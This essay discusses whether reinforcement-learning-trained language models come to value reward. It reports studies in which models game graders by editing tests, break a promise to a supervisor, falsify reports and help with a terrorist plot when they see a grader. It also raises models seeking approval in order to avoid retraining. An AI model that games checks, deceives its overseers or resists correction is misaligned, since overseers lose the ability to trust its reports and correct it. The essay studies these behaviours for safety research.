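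Other systems explicitly choose by score. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches for moves with a high estimated chance of winning. If valuing a quantity just means letting it guide every choice, these systems value their scores. But AlphaZero searches through simulated games whose rules provide no way to tamper with the result, so it is more like the planner that stores the worth of meals than the planner that predicts payments. Its skill at planning is therefore no evidence that it would press a button.

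A bolder reply is that agents come to pursue reward as they get smarter. People plan ahead and learn from reward signals in their brains, yet most say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate a life of wonderful experiences. On this view, people pursue reward badly. They find the thought of abandoning their families so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs all the pleasure they could expect in the machine. A more capable agent would add up its future rewards more accurately and enter the machine.

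But someone who simply loves their family would also refuse, and would find the thought of leaving just as unpleasant. The reply requires treating the refusal as a mistake in pursuing reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any goal fits any behavior if we assume the right mistakes. A more informative test would be whether an agent whose errors shrink with practice moves toward the machine or away from it.

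Both sides could accept the narrower claim that a system running a policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily act to maximize its reward. The remaining question would be which systems do.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models now do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks that an automatic grader scores, for instance by running tests on the model's code. A model that tries to get a high score from the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

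They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Unlike Turner's definition, this one excludes a lookup table that happens to collect reward. It also covers any grader, including a monitor that checks the model's work after training.

The simplest test would be to mention the grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by the same team, describes a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But models often suspect that such a note is a test. One decided to side with the user because it thought graders would reward that, so it was still trying to please a grader.

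Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the model further to give it the belief. They generated about 4,600 fictional documents for each belief, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained the model to predict their text. The documents described what each party preferred but never how an AI responded, so the model could not imitate a described response.

A single new belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts writing them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions. The measure is

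grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy).

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The team repeated this with two other coding-style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in place of users. They often report the gap in log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent can't go much lower or higher.

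To check the method, they trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favored the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The method worked less well on the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on the three other sets of tasks.

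The team then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run that improved o3's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises.

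Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found it could not finish its task without the tool. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other believed the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
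|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds rose from about 0.75 to 4.2. The result was similar in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports.

The team also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions was 86 points in the trained version and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the trained version and 2 in the original. The fictional documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than how to cheat in that way.

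The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

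### Pleasing the grader and valuing its approval

The experiment resembles outcome devaluation in rats. The researchers changed a belief about which action is rewarded, and the late checkpoint switched actions without practicing the new one, which a table of fixed responses can't do. Somewhere in the model, a belief about the grader combines with a tendency to do what the grader rewards.

That tendency might still fall short of valuing reward. A new employee who learns that the company prefers double quotation marks will start using them, perhaps out of habit or politeness and without caring about the company's approval. If the employee did care, we would also expect them to, for example, volunteer for work that the boss will see or give up something else to please the boss. The experiments on coding style didn't test this, because the model gave up nothing by using single quotes. The broken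 promises are better evidence, since the late checkpoint gave up honesty, but only if honesty mattered to it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, ones that rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved as well as the ordinary version and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But it complied if the prompt mentioned that its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

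This looks like a habit set off by a cue, as the lamp steers the light-follower. But an agent that valued reward would show the same pattern, because it gains nothing by misbehaving when nobody is giving out rewards. The difference would show if the agent could choose whether to be graded. An agent that values reward would look for a grader, while one with only the habit would have no reason to.

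Even a model that seeks out graders may not value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which treat approval as an end in itself, from instrumental ones, which want approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining that would change it. Both kinds get the same score on their measure. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

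### How training makes a trait more common

This tendency, whatever it is, became stronger during o3's training, and researchers have begun to work out why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be anything researchers can score in a model's behavior, such as mentioning the grader. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about what training is likely to reinforce, like Turner's, with quantities researchers can measure and compare.

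A simple version of such a calculation uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight w, which is larger for rewarded answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If s is an answer's score for the trait, the average score changes by

Cov(w, s) / E[w],

the covariance of weight and trait divided by the average weight. For example, suppose a model mentions the grader in 20 percent of its answers. Those answers succeed 60 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, and the weight is 1.2 for a success and 1 for a failure. The average weight is 1.12 for answers that mention the grader and 1.10 for the rest. One step raises the share of answers that mention the grader only to 20.3 percent, but if the success rates stayed the same, 100 steps would raise it to about 60 percent.

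Mentioning the grader doesn't have to cause the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small policy in which the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A trait positively correlated with this quality became more common and a negatively correlated trait became rarer, and the equation closely tracked both changes. The policy was just a table of probabilities, so a trait can spread through training even in an agent with no value estimate.

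More varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, according to *Physics of RL*, a post with a toy model of when training selects for reasoning about reward. To see how this could happen, suppose each training step in an environment where a strategy works multiplies that strategy's weight by 1.01. With 1,000 steps in a single environment, a local trick and a general strategy both grow about 21,000-fold, so if the general strategy started out a thousand times rarer, it stays a thousand times rarer. With ten steps in each of 100 environments, each local trick grows by only about 10 percent, while the general strategy still grows 21,000-fold. From the same starting point, the general strategy ends up about 19 times as common as the trick in any one environment.

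In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail. The boundary between where it prevails and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial likelihood and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

Turner had mentioned this possibility in his original argument, noting that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, while each task's own skills are reinforced only by that task. But he added that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that do what the tasks reward. Variety discourages narrow tricks, but it doesn't favor "do what the grader rewards" over "do what the user asked" if the grader always rewards what the user asked. The two differ only where the grader makes mistakes, and there the model that follows the grader gets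 the reward. So the accuracy of the graders may matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

### Two verdicts and the evidence they need

An interpretationist, who accepts Dennett's criterion, would say that an agent values reward if attributing a desire for reward to it predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do. In the original corridor, a desire for reward predicts the agent's behavior no better than a desire for food. For an agent that goes to the button from every cell, a desire for reward predicts better than a desire for food but no better than a desire to press buttons. For the late o3 checkpoint, "it wants to satisfy its grader" predicts the broken promises better than "it wants to do what OpenAI's leadership asks," so an interpretationist should accept the first description, at least for tasks like these.

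To extend this verdict beyond such tasks, the interpretationist would want to observe whether the model, in less familiar conflicts, would accept a harder task to get a grade or disable a grader that always gave full marks. Instrumental and terminal reward-seekers should also behave differently once a grade can no longer affect them. If the two kinds would behave the same in every situation, the interpretationist would conclude that there is no fact about which kind the model is.

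A functionalist would take the experiment as some evidence that the model values reward, because its tendency to follow the grader responds to new information and combines with beliefs, as a value state should. But the experiment doesn't identify that state. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends looking for cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions, often only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is the extent to which the actions would have been different without it. By this standard, a model could have a strong pattern for pleasing graders in coding tasks and none in conversation, so whether it values reward would have no single answer for the whole model.

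Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of this internal kind from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal activity that represented the grader. When they pushed the model's activity away from this representation during training, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward, which shows that the representation influences what the model does. But representing the grader is different from estimating how much reward each option will bring, just as knowing where to find the button is different from expecting 12 from it.

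The functionalist would therefore want researchers to find activity in the model that tracks each option's expected score, and to check that altering this activity changes the model's choice accordingly. To find out whether the model values the score for its own sake, they could also train a copy to believe that its score no longer affects its future. If the activity still tracked expected scores accurately but stopped influencing the copy's choices, the original model had been using the score as a means to something else.
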